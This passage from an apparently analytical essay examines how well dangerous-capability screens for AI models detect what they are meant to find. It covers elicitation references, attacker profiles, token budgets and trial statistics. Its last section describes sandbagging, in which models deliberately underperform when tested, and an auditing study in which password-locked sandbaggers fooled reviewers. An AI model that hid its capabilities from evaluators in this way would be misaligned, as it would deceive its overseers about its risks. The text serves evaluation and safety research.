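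*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a similar definition, also to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. It sorts tasks by whether a model's chance of solving them within a limited computing budget is above a set level. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead uses the model's average performance over a range of prompts, which has to stay above a baseline when the wording changes slightly. The two approaches can give very different results. If a model succeeds 80% of the time with one prompt out of ten and 5% of the time with each of the others, its best rate is 80% and its average is 12.5%. The average better predicts what an ordinary user will get, but the best rate is more appropriate for dangerous capabilities because an attacker who finds the good prompt has no reason to use the other nine.

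Taking the best result can make a model look capable by luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30% with every prompt, and the threshold is 50%. If a tester tries 20 prompts with 10 attempts each, there is a 96% chance that at least one prompt will reach the threshold. The tester should therefore repeat the winning method with fresh attempts before counting the model as capable.

The methods on the list must also suit the model. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison tests each model under the conditions in which it does best, even if these differ, because a prompt that helps one model may hinder another. So "the best of 50 prompts that a specialist writes for this model" is a better entry than one fixed prompt for all models.

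### How the sensitivity of an unchanged screen can change

With this definition, there is a short argument that a screen has no fixed sensitivity:

1. A screen's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags.
2. The true cases are the models that count as capable under the reference elicitation.
3. The reference elicitation changes with the methods available, the budget and the actor whom the testers fear.
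4. So a screen's sensitivity can change even if the screen and the models stay the same.

Suppose a developer screens 40 pairs of a model and a risk domain, and the screen flags 11. The developer then runs the reference elicitation on all 40 and finds 8 capable pairs. A year later, the developer repeats the elicitation on the same pairs with better tools and a larger budget, and finds 14.

| | Old reference | Stronger reference |
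|---|---|---|
| Capable pairs | 8 | 14 |
| Capable pairs that the screen flagged | 7 | 8 |
| Capable pairs that the screen cleared | 1 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 57% |
| Specificity | 88% | 88% |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 73% |
| Negative predictive value | 97% | 79% |

The stronger reference includes all the old methods, so the original 8 pairs still count as capable. Of the 6 newly capable pairs, the screen had flagged 1, which was previously counted as a false alarm, and cleared 5. Sensitivity has therefore fallen by 31 points, even though the screen's scores have not changed. A developer who followed up only the flagged pairs would think the screen had improved, because the share of flags that were correct rose from 64% to 73%.

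The argument doesn't establish whether sensitivity will rise or fall. If the stronger reference had added only 2 capable pairs, both of which the screen had flagged, sensitivity would have risen to 90%. A fall seems more likely in practice, because the pairs newly counted as capable are those whose capability took the most effort to elicit, and a low-effort screen is probably worst at finding these. A glucose test misses borderline diabetics for the same reason. The number of pairs an unchanged screen flags also limits its sensitivity as more pairs are found to be capable. This screen flags 11 pairs, so once 14 are capable, its sensitivity can't be above 79%.

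### The objection that capability is a fixed fact

One could object that only the developer's knowledge has changed. On this view, all 14 pairs were capable from the start, the old reference missed 6 of them, and the screen's sensitivity was always 57%. Similarly, the *Helicobacter* infections that histology missed in Mozambique were present whether or not anyone ran a PCR test. Harding and Sharadin give the objection some support, since they want an account of ability on which a model's abilities don't depend on how a tester elicits them.

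The objector can accept the definition of sensitivity but denies that the reference elicitation decides which models are capable. For some changes this seems right. Suppose the developer had defined a capable model as one that succeeds with the best prompt anyone could write, within a budget of 10 million tokens. If someone later found a better prompt within that budget, the developer would have been wrong about the models that succeed only with the new prompt, and the 88% figure would have been a mistake.

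But the objection doesn't work when the limits themselves change. No model that AISI tested could finish its simulated network attack on fewer than 30 million tokens. "This model can finish within 10 million tokens" and "this model can finish within 100 million tokens" are separate claims, and for some models the first is false and the second true. Nobody who accepted both would have made an error. A sensitivity of 88% can likewise be correct for the smaller budget and 57% for the larger one. If the stronger reference adds fine-tuning, Harding and Sharadin's own view tells against the objection, because the success then belongs to a new model. They could say that the original model had the ability only if a little training was enough. (Training can also teach a model something it could not do before, which needs separate treatment.)

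The objector could remove the limits altogether and call a model capable if any elicitation would make it succeed. That would fix the set of true cases, but no number of failures could then show that a model was not capable, since there would always be a method nobody had tried. And if unlimited training were allowed, almost any large model would count as capable, because enough training can turn a weak model into a strong one. That would leave hardly any non-cases on which to measure a screen's specificity.

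So capability can be a fixed fact once someone has set the limits, and the reference elicitation sets them. The developer with 40 pairs can leave the dispute open, because on either view the screen cleared 6 pairs that now count as capable, and the earlier figure of 88% did not indicate this. The two views do differ on what to expect from later corrections. These should become smaller if elicitation is gradually uncovering a fixed set of capabilities, but there is no particular reason why they should if attackers' budgets and methods keep growing.

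### Whether a stronger reference changes the answer

Changes in elicitation methods and budgets affect sensitivity only if they alter which models count as capable. A good test is to score one model before and after a serious attempt to make it more dangerous. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests. They then trained separate versions for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and for hacking, with 264 practice challenges.

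On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Part of the improvement came from removing refusals and part from greater ability. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Hacking performance barely changed. The trained version did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but by less than the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated networks without hints. Three other elicitation methods each added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues point out that the original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management or giving up too early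 on a promising approach.

A developer who added this training to the reference elicitation might therefore have to reclassify some models in biology and none in hacking, which could change the sensitivity of the biology screen but not that of the hacking screen. A reference can also become uneven if only some models get the training. Wallace and colleagues didn't give it to the rival open-weight models they used for comparison, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do at worst.

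### Letting the feared actor set the reference

A developer worried about a particular kind of attacker can avoid arbitrary limits on the reference elicitation by basing them on what that attacker could do. A model then counts as capable if the attacker could make it succeed, and the set of true cases stays the same until the attacker's means change.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, develops this idea. The developer replaces the people it fears with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as they are. For human attackers, the stand-in is a red team, a group that the developer asks to misuse the model. Whether it is good enough comes down to a comparison of labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more people than all the lone-wolf terrorists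 who might use the model, and each of them is probably more skilled. If such a team can't make the model succeed, the terrorists probably can't either. (The essay uses a different kind of stand-in for a model that may be sandbagging.)

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes a similar approach. Its evaluations are meant to approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract from a model, and they include fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights. OpenAI wants the evaluations to have "high precision and high recall", the machine learning terms for positive predictive value and sensitivity. Both figures therefore depend on which adversary OpenAI has in mind.

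Wallace and colleagues describe their assumed adversary in unusual detail. The adversary understands machine learning, can collect specialist data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers say their own effort may not have reached the model's maximum capability because their training data were limited, their tools were basic, and they didn't try adding back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A red team with more money than an attacker can still miss a method that the attacker finds.

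Whether a model counts as capable depends on who is using it, even when its scores are the same. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional hacking challenges. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machines may be able to make that many attempts, but needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. If the threshold is 75%, the model is capable for the first attacker but not the second. A screen can therefore have two correct sensitivities at once, one for each attacker, which suggests that sensitivity does not depend only on fixed facts about the models.

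To set a reference in this way, a developer has to specify which attackers it is concerned about, and few do so precisely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight*, collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve developers. The most specific came from the company Magic, which described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others described "low and moderate skill actors" or "a determined actor", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Microsoft promises in its policy to match elicitation to the resources of the relevant actors, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the policy could include more detail about the resources Microsoft assumes they have.

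A vague description of the attacker leaves too much open. Zhang asks, for instance, whether the fair test for a given actor is success within 5 attempts or 100. The proposed remedy is for developers to specify the attacker before running any tests, as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance. The specification would cover technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

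European rules take a similar approach, but their reference standard can change. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice requires signatories to match the capabilities of potential misusers and to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The first requirement could keep the standard fixed for as long as the misusers' means stay the same, but the second changes it whenever someone publishes a better method.

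### Open release and future methods

The bounding adversary works best when the developer controls who can use the model and how. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses that control, and the model becomes available to all four levels of actor that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes: ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine; professional teams, who can retrain and re-engineer it; and well-resourced actors, whose means are comparable to the original developer's.

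The developer can't set a separate reference for each level of attacker, either, because weaker attackers can use what stronger ones produce. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and a novice who could never have elicited the capability alone can then download and run it. For an openly released model, the right reference for the weakest attacker may therefore be close to the one for the strongest. Tse and colleagues accordingly recommend assessing such models by what a well-resourced actor could extract from them, not by how they behave on release. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for everyone who might work on such a model, since the stand-in would have to match the entire machine learning research community.

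A staged release can postpone the problem. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM‑5.3, a Chinese model that vetted security partners evaluated first. The developer then widened access, and published the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. It knew roughly whom the red team had to match during the early stages, but not after it published the weights.

A red team can match what attackers can do today, but it can't use techniques that nobody has invented yet, which is a problem even for models that stay on the developer's servers. Redwood Research therefore limits its argument to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay the same. To deal with change, it suggests that the developer either forecast how much elicitation will improve or periodically repeat the evaluation with the latest methods. Lone attackers mostly learn new techniques from published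 research, which the red team can read too, so a repeated evaluation should keep up with them. If the evaluation shows that a model has become dangerous, the developer can restrict access, provided nobody has stolen the weights. The developer can't do this with an open-weight model, because others already have copies.

Naming an actor and a date gives a screen a definite sensitivity, such as its sensitivity to models that a lone attacker could exploit with the methods of December 2026. But each new round of elicitation can change the list of capable models, and the developer has to apply the new methods to both the models the screen cleared and those it flagged. Repeating only the screen would not help. In the example of the 40 pairs, it would flag the same 11.

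## How detection depends on elicitation effort

The screen in that example gives each pair the same result every time, but the results of many real screens vary because a language model's output is partly random. A model that fails a task on one attempt may succeed on the next, so a tester who puts in more effort can flag more of the capable models. A screen's detection curve shows the share of capable models it flags at each level of elicitation effort, and a single sensitivity figure is one point on that curve.

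### Repeated attempts

In the simplest case, the tester gives a model n attempts at a task and flags it if at least one succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of success, then

- chance that every attempt fails = (1 − p)ⁿ
- chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the model's success rate with the screen's own prompts, tools and budget. A capable model might succeed half the time under the reference elicitation but only 2% of the time under a low-effort screen. With p = 2%, the screen detects the model 64% of the time with 50 attempts and 95% with 150. Increasing the number of attempts to 200 would add only 3 percentage points.

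Extra attempts also reduce specificity. Suppose a model falls well short of the reference threshold but succeeds once in 1,000 attempts under the screen. The screen would flag it 5% of the time with 50 attempts and 14% of the time with 150. Raising the dose of ajmaline has a similar effect.

If every attempt fails, the tester can ask how high p could still be. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

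- upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 95% upper confidence bound on p is 2.0% after 150 failures, 5.8% after 50, and 26% after 10. The probability that p is below the bound also depends on how common the capability is, so it need not be 95%.

Testers often run expensive tasks ten times or fewer. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 completed the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing only failures.

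### When a tester can conclude that a capability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats a negative finding as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester chooses a threshold success rate p₀, runs n independent trials and counts the successes. The tester assumes that the model's true success rate is at least p₀, and rejects that assumption only if a model at the threshold would be very unlikely to produce so few successes.

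With a 5% risk of error, a tester who sees no successes needs 59 trials to conclude that the success rate is below 5%, and 299 to conclude that it is below 1%. If one trial succeeds, the tester needs 93 trials instead of 59 to conclude that the rate is below 5%.

A test can also be too small to confirm that a model's success rate is below the threshold, even when it is. If the threshold is 5% and the true rate is 1%, 59 trials have only a 55% chance of producing no successes, so the tester would often fail to conclude that the model is below the threshold. With a threshold of 1% and only 50 trials, the tester could never reach that conclusion, because a model exactly at the threshold would fail all 50 trials 61% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power to support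 the policy claims that accompanied them.

They also offer a sequential test to save trials. After each trial, the tester checks whether the results fit a low success rate much better than the threshold rate, or the reverse, and stops if they do. When the capability is truly absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. Testing for several capabilities requires more trials for each one, because every test adds a chance of wrongly concluding that a capability is absent. With the Bonferroni correction, one of two they consider, a tester who checks ten capabilities divides the permitted risk of error by ten. Each capability then needs 104 trials without a success instead of 59.

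An upper bound calculated from repeated trials assumes that the trials are independent and share a single success rate, which is the rate under the elicitation the tester used. If a better prompt would raise a model's success rate from 1% to 40%, an upper bound of 5% remains correct for the old prompt, but someone who finds the better prompt would succeed 40% of the time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. A tester can accept that argument and still put an upper bound on the success rate under the elicitation tested.

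In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. In one setting they analyse, the number of tests needed depends on how much the test environments differ.

### The ceiling on detection

More attempts help only if the method has some chance of success. Suppose that 20% of capable models never succeed under the screen's method, and the other 80% each succeed 2% of the time. If u is the share of capable models out of reach, then

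- share of capable models detected = (1 − u) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

| Attempts | Detected if all are within reach | Detected if 20% are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 50 | 64% | 51% |
| 150 | 95% | 76% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The detection rate in the last column cannot exceed 80%, however many attempts the tester makes, because the method cannot elicit the capability from 20% of capable models. After 50 attempts, the screen misses that 20% and another 29% that more attempts would eventually detect, for a total of 49%. After 150 attempts, the 29% falls to 4% and the total to 24%. A tester who has already made 150 attempts should therefore spend any remaining budget on another method.

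A ceiling on sensitivity also limits how much a clear result can lower the odds that a model is capable. If sensitivity cannot exceed 80%, the likelihood ratio of a clear result is at least 0.2, even with perfect specificity. A clear result can then cut those odds by at most a factor of five, which does not meet the rule of thumb for strongly ruling something out.

A capable model may fail every attempt because it lacks a tool it needs, refuses every prompt on the tester's list, fails on purpose, or runs out of tokens. Since no model finished "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens, a tester could have used 1.5 billion on 150 attempts of 10 million each without a single success. More attempts and longer attempts are different kinds of effort, and one can't always replace the other.

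Researchers can't tell from the failures alone which kind of miss occurred, because 150 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of either zero or 1%. To measure u, they need models they already know are capable, such as models trained to hide a known ability.

Real success rates vary between tasks and do not fall neatly into two groups. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, runs each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT‑5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% success rate, GPT‑5 would have solved 98% of them at least once in six attempts, but it solved only about two thirds. It may still be able to do some of the tasks it always failed, because a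 model with a 10% success rate on a task would fail all six attempts 53% of the time.

METR (2026), in a July note on measures of ability, cites a result for AlphaCode, an early AI system for programming contests. The system's accuracy rose from nearly zero on a single attempt to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. If every problem had the same success rate, solving 15% of them in 1,000 attempts would imply a rate of about 1 in 6,000 per attempt, and a million attempts would have solved practically all of them. Accuracy rose much more slowly than that because the problems differed so much in difficulty. A tester who applies an average success rate to every problem will therefore overestimate how much repeated attempts help.

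### A detection rate that varies with danger

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, build this kind of variation into their model. They place AI systems on a single scale of danger and give the tests at each level y a detection rate r(y), which they call "test sensitivity". This is a rate per unit of danger and can be greater than 1, so it isn't a sensitivity in the sense of a share of true cases. If the danger threshold is y\* and a system's true level is y, somewhere above it, then

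- chance of missing the crossing = exp(−R), where R is the total of r between y\* and y

When r is constant, R is r × (y − y\*). With a threshold of 5 and a detection rate of 0.5, the tests would miss a system at level 10 only 8% of the time, but would miss one at level 5.5, just over the threshold, 78% of the time. The more dangerous system is easier to catch because more of the tests above the threshold apply to it.

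The detection rate can vary with the level of danger. In one scenario, Bova and colleagues suppose that evaluators lack the resources to write harder tests, so the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of missing a system at level 10 then rises from just under 10% to about 40%. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, the chance of a miss exceeds 80%. Tests that worked well at the levels of danger past models reached could therefore work poorly on the next model.

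This model has no separate term for elicitation, because r includes its quality. The formula is closely related to the one for repeated attempts, where the chance of a miss also shrinks exponentially with effort. Doubling the number of independent tests at a given level doubles r at that level, and a permanent ceiling appears only where r is zero. The model also assumes no false positives and that a system always fails tests for dangers beyond its true level.

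Bova and colleagues considered estimating r from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, a safety testing company, but concluded that the results don't translate into detection rates. Such evaluations mostly report the share of tasks a model passed. Calculating a detection rate would require knowing how dangerous the model really was.

### Measured curves

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, UK government researchers (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores change with the token budget of each attempt. They analysed up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. Models could submit several answers within an attempt, and software summarised their earlier work when it became too long for them to read at once. Five of the benchmarks cover mathematics (FrontierMath), expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam),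 computer work (TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro) and medicine (HealthBench). The other two, a set of 71 hacking tasks and "The Last Ones", are AISI's.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1 or 2 of 6 |
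| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | all 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |
| AISI hacking tasks | – | 50 million | – | all 10 |
| "The Last Ones" | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |

McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. That is a low threshold, but scores on TerminalBench were rising much faster. They rose 1.3 points when the token budget grew by little more than a third, which corresponds to about 9 points per tenfold increase. The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam do not show the large differences between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

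On "The Last Ones", the two models whose scores levelled off probably did so for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have reached the limit of its ability early, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, was already completing most of the 32 steps. Because scores can level off at a low or a high value, a tester needs to see both the slope of the curve and the score.

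The hacking curves matter most for dangerous capabilities, and they were mostly still rising. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The samples were large enough to show this trend but too small to give precise success rates.

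AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by the same number of percentage points, the model would reach about 17% at 10 million tokens and pass 20% at about 14 million. If the threshold for a capable model were 20%, a screen with a 10-million-token limit would tend to place this model below the threshold, however many attempts it averaged over.

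Larger budgets are often affordable. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so 150 attempts at one task would cost about $1,500. But costs grow quickly when testing many models on many tasks, and because each doubling of the budget brings an equal gain, each further gain costs twice as much as the last.

Some tests deliberately stop at a low token budget. AISI tracks progress in hacking with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, because the latest models would otherwise solve nearly every task and the results would no longer distinguish between them. GPT‑5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and all six on every attempt without it. The cap is reasonable for comparing models, but using it to screen for dangerous capabilities would lower the screen's sensitivity.

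### Newer models and fixed budgets

A screen with a fixed token budget may miss more of what models can do as they improve. AISI measured each model's time horizon for hacking, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the estimated trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

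Part of the reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, a task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week-long one needs billions. A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. If the dangerous capability is carrying out a long attack, the budget may allow enough tokens to finish short practice tasks but not the attack.

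METR's results for software tasks differ. METR gave GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. METR (2026) later raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million, which barely changed the model's time horizon. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, also found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it studied.

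These findings can all be correct. METR tested two models from late 2025, mainly on software tasks, while AISI's steepest curves come from later models on hacking tasks. AISI cites METR's results as a reason to doubt that the gains extend to all software work. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit, but TerminalBench and METR's tasks both allow this, so that can't fully explain the difference.

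The shape of the curve also depends on how a researcher measures it. Running one long attempt and recording the score at each point along the way, with unfinished work counted as failure, takes the least compute. But METR points out that an agent may plan its work differently for a large budget than for a small one. An agent with 32 million tokens may have nothing to submit after 5 million, though it would have finished something if 5 million had been its limit. Curves drawn this way may understate performance at small budgets and exaggerate the benefit of large ones. METR says it isn't clear how large this effect is.

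Readers of many published scores can't tell where on the curve the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including developers' announcements and system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and found that 42 gave no token budget and 34 did not state the number of independent attempts per task. Anthropic reported a limit of 1 million tokens per task for Mythos Preview on TerminalBench, while Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no limit of any kind for the same benchmark.

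### When a flat curve is a limit of the method

A curve that has levelled off shows that more of the same effort adds little. *AgentXploit* (2026) compared an automated hacking system of the same name with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on known security flaws. Codex exploited 38.4% of the targets on the first attempt with its default token limit, 45.8% with four times as many tokens, and 46.3% with the same limit as AgentXploit. AgentXploit, which uses one agent to analyse the target and another to attack it, exploited 59.3%. A tester who had only the Codex results could easily have mistaken about 46% for the limit of what AI could do on these targets.

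A tester can get different results, even without new tools, by dividing the same number of tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total. On HealthBench, where extra tokens in a single attempt made almost no difference, the share of questions with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share solved rose from 42% to 61%. The blogger joelbkr observes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that a single attempt usually levels off over time, while further independent attempts can keep adding successes.

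Replacing one long attempt with ten short ones helped little on tasks that require sustained work. On FrontierMath, it raised the average only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse. A tester who does not know whether a dangerous capability requires sustained work should try both approaches.

How a failed attempt ends gives some indication of what to change. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsolved attempts ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer, so a larger budget would probably have helped little. On TerminalBench, more than a third of unsolved attempts ran out of tokens, which is a reason to raise the limit.

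Feedback can matter as much as budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers raised its score by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points without it. Someone attacking a computer system usually gets this kind of feedback because an exploit either works or doesn't, while someone following a model's advice on a biological weapon might wait weeks for it. The reference elicitation should give the model the feedback that the feared actor would have. A screen without that feedback may have a lower ceiling in hacking than in biology.

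More elaborate tooling is not always better. METR compared its own simple software for running agents with the developers' specialised products and found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT‑5. GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max seemed to do much worse in the specialised product. Its time horizon there was below one hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's software, though the two sets of tasks were not identical. METR suspects that OpenAI designed the product for work in which a person regularly checks on the agent.

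## Models that underperform on purpose

Better tools, prompts and token budgets bring out a capability only if the model is trying to succeed. A sandbagging model underperforms on purpose. Unlike the heart in a drug challenge, it can recognise that it is being tested, and its answers may depend on whether it does. A screen's sensitivity then depends partly on the model's policy, the rule that links its behaviour to its situation.

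### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Take the screen from the first worked example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and suppose that every capable model in the sample behind those figures was trying its best. In the next generation, some capable models answer exactly as an incapable model would. A screen that looks only at answers can't tell these models from incapable ones, so it flags them as often as it raises false alarms, which is 20% of the time. If s is the share of capable models that sandbag in this way, then

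- average sensitivity = (1 − s) × 90% + s × 20%

The average is 90% if no capable model sandbags, 55% if half of them do and 20% if all of them do. Testing more of the old models would not help the developer estimate s, because none of them sandbagged. The share could also change abruptly. A developer's models often have similar training, so whatever leads one to sandbag may affect the others.

A screen's worst-case sensitivity is the lowest chance that it flags a capable model under any policy in a stated set. This screen flags 20% of incapable models, so if the set includes perfect imitation of an incapable model, the worst-case sensitivity is at most 20%. The screen clears 80% of both imitators and incapable models, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a negative result doesn't help distinguish between them.

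The worst case for the tester is better if the model can't carry out the most effective policies for underperforming. For example, if a model can underperform only by giving absurd answers, the tester can easily notice. The worst case may also be better if the tester can train the model or examine its internal computation instead of only reading its answers.

Average sensitivity is a reasonable guide when failures are unrelated to the test, such as when a model lacks a tool, but it is a poor guide for a model that adapts to the test. For example, a new model might have been trained on descriptions of the screen, and the screen's good record with older models would then not guarantee that it works on the new one.

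### One decision, many attempts

Sandbagging also undermines the formula for repeated attempts, which assumes that the attempts are independent. Each attempt may start a new conversation, but the model is the same and the prompt usually is too. If something in the prompt leads the model to treat the task as a test, it will probably do so every time.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a capable model sandbags on a given task, and that it otherwise succeeds in half of its attempts. If the model "decided" afresh on each attempt, its success rate would be 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, and the chance of n failures in a row would be 0.65ⁿ. If one decision covers all the attempts, then

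- chance that every attempt fails = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5ⁿ

| Attempts | Missed if the model decides each time | Missed if it decides once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 5 | 12% | 32% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 30% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 30% |

The two cases look identical after one attempt, but if the model makes a single decision, the chance of a miss never falls below 30% however many attempts it gets, so the detection rate can't exceed 70%. A single decision also invalidates the usual statistics for a negative finding. After 59 failures in a row, a tester would normally conclude that the success rate is below 5%, but this model fails all 59 attempts 30% of the time.

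Repeating the same test on cleared models will not help detect those that underperform on purpose, but varying the prompts and tasks should, because some versions may not look like a test.

### The auditing games

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied whether testers can recognise sandbagging. The researchers came from AISI, the AI company Anthropic and the safety research group FAR.AI. A small red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a small blue team had to identify which ones.

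The sandbaggers were password-locked models, which show a capability only when a set string appears in the prompt, so the red team could prove the capability was there. On at least one task, a sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it. A benign model could score no more than 5 points below the model it was made from. The red team could also give any model harmless quirks, so that the blue team couldn't win by flagging every model that behaved oddly. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model, and give understandable evidence for its accusations.

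In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team had caught one of two sandbaggers, become moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three benign models. In the first phase of the final game, it had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It did not learn its results between the phases.

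| Model | Behaviour | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In phase one the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It accused all three benign models and said it was confident that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. In phase two it was right about Cedar and Maple but switched to the wrong answer on Oak, so it classified two of the five models correctly. The team's stated probabilities may overstate its real confidence, since the rules rewarded extreme answers.

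Reading the answers failed because Cedar's deliberate mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. Yew was a weak model, but it appeared large, so the team expected more of it and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging. Expectations similarly influenced the people who read cervical smears knowing each woman's history.

Prompting was no more reliable. The team hoped that a good prompt would raise a sandbagger's score much more than a benign model's, but benign models often gained just as much, sometimes from prompts unrelated to the task. The probes did point to Cedar, but the team didn't rely on them, partly because they also reacted to harmless quirks.

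Training worked much better. For each task, the blue team took one correct solution from a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly and kept the version that scored best. This always raised Cedar above the score it reached with its password, and its gain on each task roughly matched how far it had been underperforming. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges, but when Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. One demonstration per task was enough to restore full performance in both sandbaggers.

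It sometimes improved benign models too. Baobab, which was benign, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the blue team continued to accuse it of underperforming on purpose. The small reference model, which the team knew to be benign, gained 10 points on a reasoning task. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

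### Why removal is easier than detection

To remove sandbagging, a tester needs only to ensure that no model ends up scoring below its ability, so it doesn't matter if the same training also improves a benign model. But a tester who wants to detect sandbagging has to distinguish a sandbagger's gain from a benign model's, and benign models often have unused ability too. A rule that flagged every gain of 10 points would have caught Cedar and Oak, but it would also have wrongly flagged Baobab.

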